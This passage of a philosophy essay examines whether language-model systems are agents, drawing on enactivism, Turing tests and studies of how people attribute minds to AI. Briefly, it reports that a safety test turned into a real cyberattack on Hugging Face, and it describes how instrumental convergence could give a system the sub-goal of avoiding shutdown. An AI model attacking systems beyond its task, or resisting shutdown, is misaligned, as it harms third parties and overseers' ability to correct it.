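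- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is a source of activity and isn't merely pushed around. A gliding bird gets nearly all its energy from the wind, but it steers.
- **Normativity.** The system regulates what it does by norms that come from its own organisation. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because of what keeps it going.

The fifth system does badly on the first and third conditions. We decide whether your email account and the file of notes are part of it, and a company keeps the system's computers running. If the railway refuses your refund, that doesn't threaten the system's existence.

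Here is how the four accounts classify the six systems. Some of the entries extend an account to cases that its supporters haven't discussed.

| System | Sensitive to later consequences | Dimensions of agency | Maintains itself | Accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | No | None | No | No |
| Search engine | Not usually | Little goal-directedness | No | No |
| Text predictor | Borderline | Some goal-directedness | No | No |
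| Chat model | Yes, within a reply | Some planning as well | No | No |
| Model in a loop | Yes | More efficacy and planning | No | Not at present |
| Goal-revising system | Yes, and may have desires | More autonomy, perhaps intentionality | Not by learning alone | Only if people could hold it to its actions |

The self-maintenance column is the same in every row. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, is a gradualist about living things and traces a continuous development from self-maintaining protocells, which are simpler than any living cell, to human autonomy. Adding memory, tools and feedback to a machine is a different kind of development. It could make the machine far more capable than a bacterium without bringing it any closer to being an agent in the self-maintaining sense.

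### Computers that don't care

The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". In The Transmitter (2025), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell predicts that scaling up language models won't produce general intelligence, because they aren't alive or anchored in the world and "can't die".

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What*, develop the idea into an argument that human language has three features language models lack. They belong to the enactive school, which studies minds as activities of living bodies. Embodiment means a speaker has a body with needs. Participation means she speaks as part of something people are doing together, such as a job interview, which limits what she can sensibly say next. Precariousness means the processes that make up a living thing tend to break it down unless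 their overall organisation keeps counteracting this. For example, hunger makes you look for food, and looking for food makes you hungrier.

The main example is "algospeak", the altered spelling and vocabulary that people use online to get past automatic moderation. Someone who writes "unalive" for "kill" may be trying to keep an account that she depends on for friends or income. A model can also write "unalive" in the right places, but it doesn't lose friends or income if the platform deletes the post.

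Applied to agency in general, the argument goes like this:

1. To act, a system has to care how things turn out.
2. A system can care only if its own continuation depends on what it does.
3. A language model's continuation doesn't depend on what it writes. A company maintains it, whether or not it gets your refund.
4. So a language model doesn't act, and more memory and better tools wouldn't change that.

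One reply is that engineers could build something precarious. They could give the fifth system a bank account and have it pay for its computing from what it earns, so that it stops running when the money is gone. An enactivist would say this isn't enough, and I think that's right, because the owner could remove the rule with a line of code and the system doesn't produce or repair any of its own parts. A robot that had to find energy and replace its worn components would come closer. An artificial protocell might meet all the conditions, since Barandiaran and colleagues say their definition isn't restricted to living organisms. Birhane and McGann likewise limit their conclusion to models in their present form, though they think the missing features are probably incompatible in principle with current designs.

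Even the enactive argument doesn't make the difference between people and machines radical in Adler's sense, because self-maintenance is a physical process that a system can do more or less of. The argument does imply that language models can't become agents through the extensions engineers are now adding to them.

Another reply denies the second step. If a pill made you immortal and free of hunger, pain and illness, you would presumably still care whether your daughter was happy, and you would still be acting when you drove to see her. People also die for causes that can't help them survive. Precariousness may explain how caring first evolved without being necessary for every later action.

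An enactivist can answer that other things besides bodies are precarious. The immortal parent could still lose her friendships, habits and sense of who she is, which she maintains through what she does. Birhane and McGann recognise precariousness in skilled activity and social life as well as in biology. But this makes the requirement easier for machines to meet. The sixth system might have a network of learned goals and habits that its own activity kept stable and that would decay without use.

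The argument works better as an account of interests. Nothing seems to be good or bad for the fifth system itself, which is a reason not to feel sorry for it when the railway refuses the refund. The system could still be pursuing the refund, in which case it has a goal without a stake in the outcome. That combination is rare among animals but might be normal among machines.

### "It only does what it is told"

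Current systems can work on one task for many hours, and the person who set the task may not know what the system is doing for most of that time. When you told the fifth system to get your money back, you didn't tell it to look for a rule that whoever refused the refund had overlooked, because you didn't know there was one.

A system with a goal will often need sub-goals that nobody mentioned. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) explains this with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. A saw has to be hard if it is to cut wood, and the person who wants the saw doesn't have to want hardness separately. A system asked to get you a train refund likewise needs access to your booking. Other sub-goals come about by accident, when a complicated system meets circumstances its designers didn't foresee. For example, the system might cancel both your outward and return journeys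 because the railway's website treats them as one booking. According to the paper, neither kind of sub-goal is a malfunction, so engineers can't remove them as they would a bug.

In 2026, a safety test at OpenAI turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Do AI agents have minds* (2026), an article by the philosopher Tom Cochrane in Information Age, cites the incident as an example of the complex and unexpected sub-goals that AI agents develop.

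"It only does what it is told" is therefore true of most final goals and false of a great many steps. If "told" covers anything that follows from the instruction and the circumstances, the sentence also describes an employee who finds a clever way to do what her manager asked. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) argues that current AI lacks genuine agency because it operates within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". That fits a chess program well but a language model less well, since the user gives the model an objective in ordinary words that leave a lot open. For example, a user who writes "Get my money back" hasn't specified whether a voucher would be acceptable.

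Almost any goal is easier to achieve if a system keeps running, has plenty of resources and nobody interferes. Writers on AI risk call this the convergence of instrumental goals, and it could give a system the sub-goal of avoiding being switched off. This would reverse the order found in the self-preservation that enactivists ask for, though the two might look alike. The bacterium stays alive by seeking sugar, while the system would stay on in order to get a refund.

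### "Its goals are not its own"

Cochrane concedes the point about sub-goals but makes a stronger objection. A footballer who runs past a defender is trying to score, and without that larger aim the run would be mere activity. In the same way, he argues, a system's sub-goals are meaningless without the aims of the people who instruct it. He thinks a real agent promotes things it cares about, and that living things can have goals of their own because their minds grow out of keeping their bodies alive.

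The football example proves less than it seems to. A professional may run past the defender because her coach told her to, in a game whose rules she didn't help make, but it is still her run. An aim can be your own even if you got it from somebody else. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) says that a language model's values come mostly from the people who wrote its training texts. But people also get their values from parents, neighbours and evolution, which gave them a liking for sugar that few people chose.

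The footballer is different because she wants other things too. She can weigh the coach's instruction against her sore knee, her contract and her opinion of the coach, and she can refuse. She may also come to love the game for its own sake, even if someone else first made her play. This is close to Butlin's requirement that goals develop together. It also gives "its own" a meaning that we can test without tracing where a goal came from.

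A chat model's post-training leaves it with some tendencies that it brings to every task. It may refuse to write a threatening letter to the railway when you ask for one, so your instructions aren't all that determines its behaviour. It is hard to say whether that refusal reflects a value of its own or a limit that its makers imposed, and one could ask the same about a child's honesty. The goal of getting the refund is much more clearly not the system's own, because the system drops it completely if you delete the request from the notes.

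### Which thing is the agent?

The railway may use the same model to answer claims. The same weights would then produce the arguments both for and against your refund. If there is an agent here with a goal, it can't simply be the model. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should stop treating systems built on language models as normal agents, partly because of difficulties like this. They say an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same thing during a task, be recognisable from one session to the next, and have descriptions, aims and actions that don't contradict each other.

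Perrier and Bennett trace the difficulties to four features of the underlying model. It keeps no record between calls, so the notes have to supply the whole history each time. It picks tokens partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can differ. Small changes in wording can have large effects, so "get my money back" may lead to different behaviour from "request a refund". Finally, the model receives everything as tokens, so it works from a description of the railway's website and may miss whatever the description leaves out. They think adding memory and tools hides these features without removing them.

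Perrier and Bennett are right that this matters for anyone relying on such a system, and their proposal to measure its stability before, during and after use is good. But an unstable system may still be an agent. People are inconsistent too. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* mentions that we eat without restraint when we are hungry and remember that we want to lose weight once we are less hungry. A person with severe amnesia who has to read her own notes to find out what she was doing still acts as an agent when she follows them.

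Perhaps the agent is one run of the loop, including the model, the notes and the tools, from your request until the refund arrives. That would be a short-lived agent with one main purpose. It would meet Butlin's test, score modestly on Dung's dimensions and fail the enactive conditions. Millière and Buckner similarly conclude that such systems may have limited agency but are still more like passive tools than people.

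The sixth system would be easier to identify if learning changed the model itself. Notes are the kind of addition that Boyle thought could never transform a creature's other capacities. You can copy them, edit them or give them to a different model. Goals that a system learned through changes to its weights would be much harder to separate from the rest of what it does. Engineers could test for this by wiping the notes, giving the system an unrelated task and checking whether it still favoured the trains that are rarely cancelled.

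## How fluent language affects judgements of mind

Most people who use a language model judge it by what it writes, not by wiping its notes or altering its weights to see what happens. Philosophers have also proposed using conversation to tell whether a machine can think, and several language models have now passed the best-known version of that test.

### Descartes, Turing and Adler

Descartes thought no machine could answer aptly whatever people said to it, though he wrote, in a passage Millière and Buckner quote, that even "the dullest of men" can do this. Conversation is a demanding test because nobody can prepare a machine for every question.

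In 1950 Alan Turing based a test on a parlour game. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions, and the man tries to pass as the woman. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Rapaport explains in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) that Turing meant this to replace the question "Can machines think?", which Turing considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Turing also forecast that in about 2000 a machine would fool 30% of judges for five minutes. People often treat this as the test's pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing did not intend it as one.

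In his 1967 lecture, Adler presented Turing's game as a modern form of Descartes's challenge. He argued that if a machine played so well that the interrogator could only guess, this would prove that matter can think and that people differ from the rest of nature only superficially in kind. Repeated failures by machines would make a radical difference in kind more probable but could never prove it. Adler expected an answer within 50 to 150 years.

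In a 1966 lecture, *Mortimer Adler lectures; Man and machine, part 2*, Adler explained why a machine's success at conversation would prove more than its failure. If a dolphin learned to converse, you could still suppose that something immaterial was at work in it. But engineers assemble a machine step by step from material parts, so to suppose the same about a machine, you would have to think that something immaterial had entered it unnoticed. If the machine failed, engineers could always blame the technology of the day.

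Adler also required that the machine learn English, starting with no more built-in knowledge than an infant has, and that it be capable of mistakes that weren't mechanical faults. A computer that followed pathways a programmer had laid down wouldn't count.

### Five minutes on a split screen

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the test with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 online workers. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine on a split screen. Both tried to seem human, and after at most five minutes the interrogator chose which one was the person. The win rate is how often interrogators mistook the machine for the person, so random guessing would give 50%.

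| Machine | Instructions | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a particular character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Play a particular character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Seem human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Seem human | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | Fixed rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Seem human | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 played an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators picked it as the human over the real person nearly three times out of four. Jones and Bergen then ran 396 fifteen-minute games. Playing the same character, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%.

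The score an interrogator needs to show that she isn't guessing depends on the number of games. Adler thought she would have to be right 85 or 90% of the time, but in 100 games, someone who guessed would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time. Jones and Bergen had enough games to show that interrogators could tell ELIZA from a person, so not all of the interrogators were guessing.

Other versions of the test give different results. *Who are you?* describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. They correctly identified bots 60% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, a language with much less training text than English. The model passed the Finnish test too, although the researchers had expected Finnish judges to do better than American ones.

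The table suggests that the test doesn't measure intelligence very well. GPT-4.5 had the same weights in both sets of games, so its knowledge and ability to reason were the same, but its win rate doubled when it was given a description of a character to play. Without that description, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA, which can't reason.

In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by pointing to style, such as a typo, and some of the most accurate verdicts relied on a witness not knowing something. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, or fails to fit their idea of a machine.

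Jones and Bergen also argue that models can't win by superficial tricks alone, because a winning model has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. That is true of the people in this study, but they were behaving as themselves. Jones and Bergen suggest that these people might have matched the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who used slang.

Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, probably because people have written so much about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. But in a test among rock climbers mentioned in *Cultural Competence in Context*, the model could use climbing slang and state facts about climbing but couldn't talk convincingly about its physical side. The two results are compatible if people have written far more about love than about how to shift your weight on a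 small foothold.

### A table of every conversation

Block's imaginary machine, which looks up its replies in a table, shows why passing the Turing test doesn't settle whether a machine thinks. The table contains every typed conversation of up to an hour that two people could have, except those in which the second speaker says something no sensible person would say. Whenever the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as the current one has and prints the next line.

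*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that has an apt answer to anything you might say, but finds its answers only by searching a list of conversations. The machine would satisfy both Descartes and Turing, but Block thought the only intelligence it showed would be that of the people who chose the conversations. He used the word "psychologism" for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible conversation even though only one was intelligent.

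No one could build the table. Suppose the judge types 500 words in an hour and has ten sensible choices for each. The machine then needs replies for about:

10⁵⁰⁰ conversations

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine that passes an hour-long test must therefore produce its replies in a far more compact way than the machine in Block's example. So although the example shows that passing the test is not the same as thinking, it doesn't show that passing is poor evidence of thinking.

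"Some more compact way" could mean anything from general reasoning to blending stock phrases by similarity, and these are hard to tell apart in an ordinary chat. Experiments that alter a network's internal states can distinguish them better.

By Adler's own rule, the results of Jones and Bergen count heavily against a radical difference. The models also come close to meeting his conditions. Nobody wrote their replies in advance, they learned English from examples, and they make mistakes that aren't caused by hardware faults. However, they needed far more text than any child hears, and the judges weren't experts.

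The weak step in Adler's argument is the inference from conversation to conceptual thought. He defended it by saying that speech is our reason for attributing conceptual thought to people and denying it to animals. That was reasonable when only people could speak. But a language model learns from an enormous record of what people have said, which could also explain its apt replies. Someone who believes in the radical difference can make this objection to Adler, but must then give up conversation as the visible sign of human intellect.

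### ELIZA and LaMDA

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords and turning the user's own words into a question or request. If a user mentioned their mother, it might ask them to say more about their family, though it had no information about families. Users still attributed human qualities to it, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect.

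Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on his program ELIZA for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. She may have wanted privacy without thinking the program understood her, as people do when they write in a diary, although the story is famous as an example of someone mistaking a program for a mind.

In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was conscious. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), LaMDA had written that it was aware of its existence and felt "happy or sad at times". Few if any experts agreed with Lemoine. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) uses the case to show that technical expertise doesn't protect people from confusing fluent language with consciousness. In the Turing tests, interrogators who knew about language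 models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than the others.

LaMDA's statements about its feelings were weak evidence that it had any, because people often write about their feelings. A model trained on their writing would probably produce similar sentences whether or not it felt anything. A model's denial that it has feelings is just as weak as evidence, since engineers can train it to deny having them.

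### What the surveys measured

In 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported that 67% of US adults attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT. The University of Waterloo says they surveyed 300 people, and quotes Colombatto as saying that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality".

The 67% figure makes the belief sound stronger than it was. People answered on a scale from 1 (clearly not conscious) to 100 (clearly conscious), and anyone who chose 2 or more counted towards the 67%. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), a later study of 410 US adults, found that 57% chose a number above 1, but the median answer was 6. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a survey of 1,736 people in Poland, similarly counts 74% as attributing at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT.

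People give more cautious answers when asked directly about probability. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that some AI system already had experiences. In May 2024 the median answer was 5% for the public and 1% for the researchers.

Some answers may not express beliefs. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that someone can say a chatbot is conscious without believing it. Similarly, people say that their car doesn't like cold mornings without believing that it has likes or dislikes.

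The most useful result for the dispute about reasoning is that people separate intelligence from feeling. Participants in the 2025 study by Colombatto and colleagues rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. They gave abilities such as planning, reasoning and memory an average of 59, and states such as fear, happiness and guilt an average of 12. Those averages should have been much closer if most people thought of a mind as one inseparable package, as Masley suspects.

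People don't completely separate what an AI can do from whether it has experiences. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most of the public thought an AI would need experiences to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, but most AI researchers didn't. Someone who holds the public's view and then reads a good novel by a language model has reason to conclude that the model has experiences.

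Beliefs about intelligence also affected what people did. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants which of two countries had the larger population, showed them an answer that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and let them change their own answer. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, but those who rated it as more conscious did not. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as people's own first answers, so following it didn't make them more accurate.

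### Which words make a difference

Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, asked 123 people in South Korea to rate how conscious the writer seemed in each of 99 passages by Claude 3 Opus. The participants knew that an AI had written the passages. The researchers scored each passage for eight features, such as emotion, knowledge and fluency, and calculated how each feature affected each person's ratings.

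The features reliably predicted the ratings for 82 of the participants. Passages in which the model reflected on itself seemed more conscious to 39 of these people, and passages expressing emotion seemed more conscious to 35. Passages displaying knowledge seemed less conscious to 39. Fluency, which included metaphor, humour and casual speech, made passages seem more conscious to one group and less conscious to another.

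So among well-written passages, extra polish matters less than whether the model writes about itself and its feelings. The experiment didn't test clumsy writing, because Claude didn't produce any. It also can't separate the effects of style and content, since the passages covered different subjects, such as loneliness and the French Revolution.

In an experiment with 2,165 people, *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Michelle Cohn and colleagues varied how a system delivered the same information. The system called itself either "I" or "the system", and participants either only read its answers or also heard them. Hearing a voice made the system seem more human and its information more accurate. The word "I" made the information seem more accurate on only one of the topics, so first-person speech may have less effect than people often assume.

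These studies concern how things seem to people. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) argues that the cues that influence human judgement may not correspond to whatever would make a system conscious. The same applies to reasoning. For example, a typo can make a witness seem human without indicating how well the witness thinks.

### Comparing likelihoods

Suppose you ask a stranger on a train why the Moon has phases, and she gives you a clear and correct explanation. You would probably conclude that she understands it. The same explanation from a language model, word for word, is weaker evidence. Bayes' theorem shows why:

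odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer | understands) / P(answer | doesn't understand)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the answer would be if the speaker understood with how probable it would be if she didn't. The numbers in this table are only illustrative:

| Evidence | Probability with understanding | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio |
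|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger explains the phases fluently | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 |
| A model explains the phases fluently | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| A model solves an unfamiliar problem about phases | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 |

If you start at even odds that the speaker understands the phases, the explanation raises the probability to about 95% for the stranger but only 55% for the model. The difference comes entirely from the third column. A stranger who didn't understand the phases would probably hesitate, contradict herself or admit it, because it is hard to improvise a good explanation. A model has learned from thousands of good explanations, so it would probably produce one even if it didn't understand the phases.

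*RogueAI* (2026) makes a similar point about the Turing test, which was based on the assumption that fluent, apt text was a scarce signal of the thinking behind it. Fluent text is no longer scarce. The Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér wrote that what is dimly said is dimly thought. *AI and its consequences for the written word* warns against concluding the reverse, that what is clearly said must have been clearly thought. Even Tegnér's version has exceptions, since some people who lose nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and play chess.

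Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, says that using the same tests to build and evaluate a system is circular. This is a good objection to judging a model by how human it sounds, since training selects for text like ours. But schools also train students on old exam papers, and an exam still works if the questions are new and a student can't answer them just by imitating earlier answers.

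The unfamiliar problem in the table could be about a planet with two moons that are always on opposite sides of it. If one moon is full, what does the other look like? The other moon is dark, because it lies between the planet and the sun. Someone who had only memorised an explanation of our own Moon might well get this wrong. If the model gets it right, the combined ratio is 1.2 × 8 = 9.6, and your confidence rises from 55% to about 91%.

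Further fluent answers add little evidence of understanding. Ten explanations with a ratio of 1.2 each would give a combined ratio of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, only if they were independent evidence, and they aren't. If training on human explanations made the first answer fluent, it will make the other nine fluent too. Someone who chats with a model every day for a year can collect thousands of impressive replies and have little more evidence of understanding than she had in the first week. Treating each reply as new evidence might help explain why frequent users attribute more consciousness to ChatGPT, though people who already find it mind-like may use it more.

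The even starting odds are also unrealistic for the stranger, because you know before she speaks that she has a human brain and has probably been to school. Much of our confidence in other people's understanding comes from knowledge like this, not from what they say. We know less about what to expect from a language model, so we must rely more on evidence from what it does.

A likelihood ratio close to 1 means that fluency tells you little either way. It is not evidence that the model lacks understanding.

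### Discounting good work by machines

People also make the opposite mistake and undervalue work they believe a machine produced. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked people to rate poems by well-known poets and by ChatGPT. They told some participants that a person had written the poems and others that an AI had. The AI label lowered the ratings, whoever had actually written the poem. When participants had to guess whether a person or an AI wrote each poem, they did slightly worse than chance.

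Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) found something similar with personal messages. Participants described a difficult situation and received a reply written by a person or a language model and labelled, sometimes falsely, as human or AI. The model's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI. People may reasonably feel less heard when they believe no one heard them, so the label's effect isn't necessarily a bias.

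An argument's validity, by contrast, doesn't depend on who produced it. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) compared short moral explanations by people and by a language model. US adults who didn't know the source preferred the model's explanations and rated them as more intelligent and trustworthy. Yet the same participants were rather unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice, averaging 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. If they had known the source from the start, they might have missed the qualities they saw in the text.

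The source matters when you can't check the work. A lawyer who knows that models sometimes invent cases is right to distrust a model's citation she hasn't looked up. Once she has found the case and read it, she has no reason to trust it less because a model suggested it.

People can also be less forgiving of a machine's errors than of a person's. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), many participants who saw a statistical model make some forecasting mistakes then preferred to rely on a human forecaster, even when they had seen the model do better. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. So people aren't always biased against machines, and seeing a machine make a mistake may be part of what triggers the bias.

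Researchers can make a similar error when they test language models. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of it in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). "Auxiliary oversight" means overlooking an obstacle that keeps a model from showing an ability it has. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means denying that a model has an ability just because it does the task differently from people.

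Some earlier models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives tokens, not letters, so the spelling is not directly visible in its input, but many people took the error as proof that the models couldn't count or didn't understand words. People make odd errors too. Two equal lines look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards, yet nobody concludes that people can't compare lengths.

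GPT-4.5's Turing test results are an even simpler example. Anyone who tested it with only the basic instructions would have reported that it couldn't pass as a person, but the same network passed easily once the researchers told it what kind of person to be.

If defenders of models blame every failure on a hidden obstacle, no failure can count as evidence that a model lacks an ability. A claim that an obstacle caused a failure should therefore come with a test. If tokens caused a model to miscount letters in "strawberry", typing the word with spaces between its letters should help. If the model still miscounts, that explanation is much less convincing.

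The charge of mechanistic chauvinism also has a limit. The small network that added hours on a clock by combining sines and cosines was not worse at adding just because people use a different method. But a difference in method does matter if the method fails sooner, for example by working only on numbers like those in training. The objection is then to the method's limited range, and it would apply equally to a person who used it.

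Standards can also change after a machine meets them. Jones and Bergen suggest that people now see social skill as the mark of a human because computers have become so good at logic and calculation. It is reasonable to drop a test that turns out not to measure what we thought it did, as with the Turing test and intelligence, but much less reasonable to drop one only because a machine passed it. One safeguard is to ask whether you would deny understanding to a person who failed the new test.

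### Evidence that doesn't depend on style

Turing compared a version of his game to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". A good examiner listens to the prepared answer and then changes the question. Rapaport, borrowing terms from Dennett, distinguishes this kind of "aggressive probing" from "friendly conversation". Most people have only friendly conversations with a model, in which fluency matters most.

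Rapaport thinks that whether we take a model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. The advice experiment showed that this is true of some social effects. But if a model recommends a drug dose for a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses, the patient needs the model to have worked out the dose correctly, however intelligent the doctor thinks it is.

A model's writing style does not affect the result when a computer runs its code or checks its proof. In other subjects, examiners can get some of the same benefit by asking for a bare answer, such as a number or a chess move. They can also have someone rewrite answers from people and models in one plain style and remove the labels showing which are which before the judges see them. This would keep judges from marking down a model's good reasoning out of prejudice, or marking up its bad reasoning because it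 is well written.

Tests of commitment also remain useful even though fluent language can sway judgements of mind. One such test is whether a model that withdraws a claim also gives up the conclusions it had drawn from that claim, which a single fluent reply can't show.

A person's reports are one of our main sources of information about what she feels, but a language model's reports are much weaker evidence of consciousness because it learned to write them from people. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a test that would rule out such imitation. Engineers would keep a system away from everything people have said about consciousness and see whether it came up with the idea by itself. For a language model, they would have to remove the philosophy and also every diary, love letter and novel in which someone describes how something felt, and the remaining text might not be enough to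 teach it to converse.
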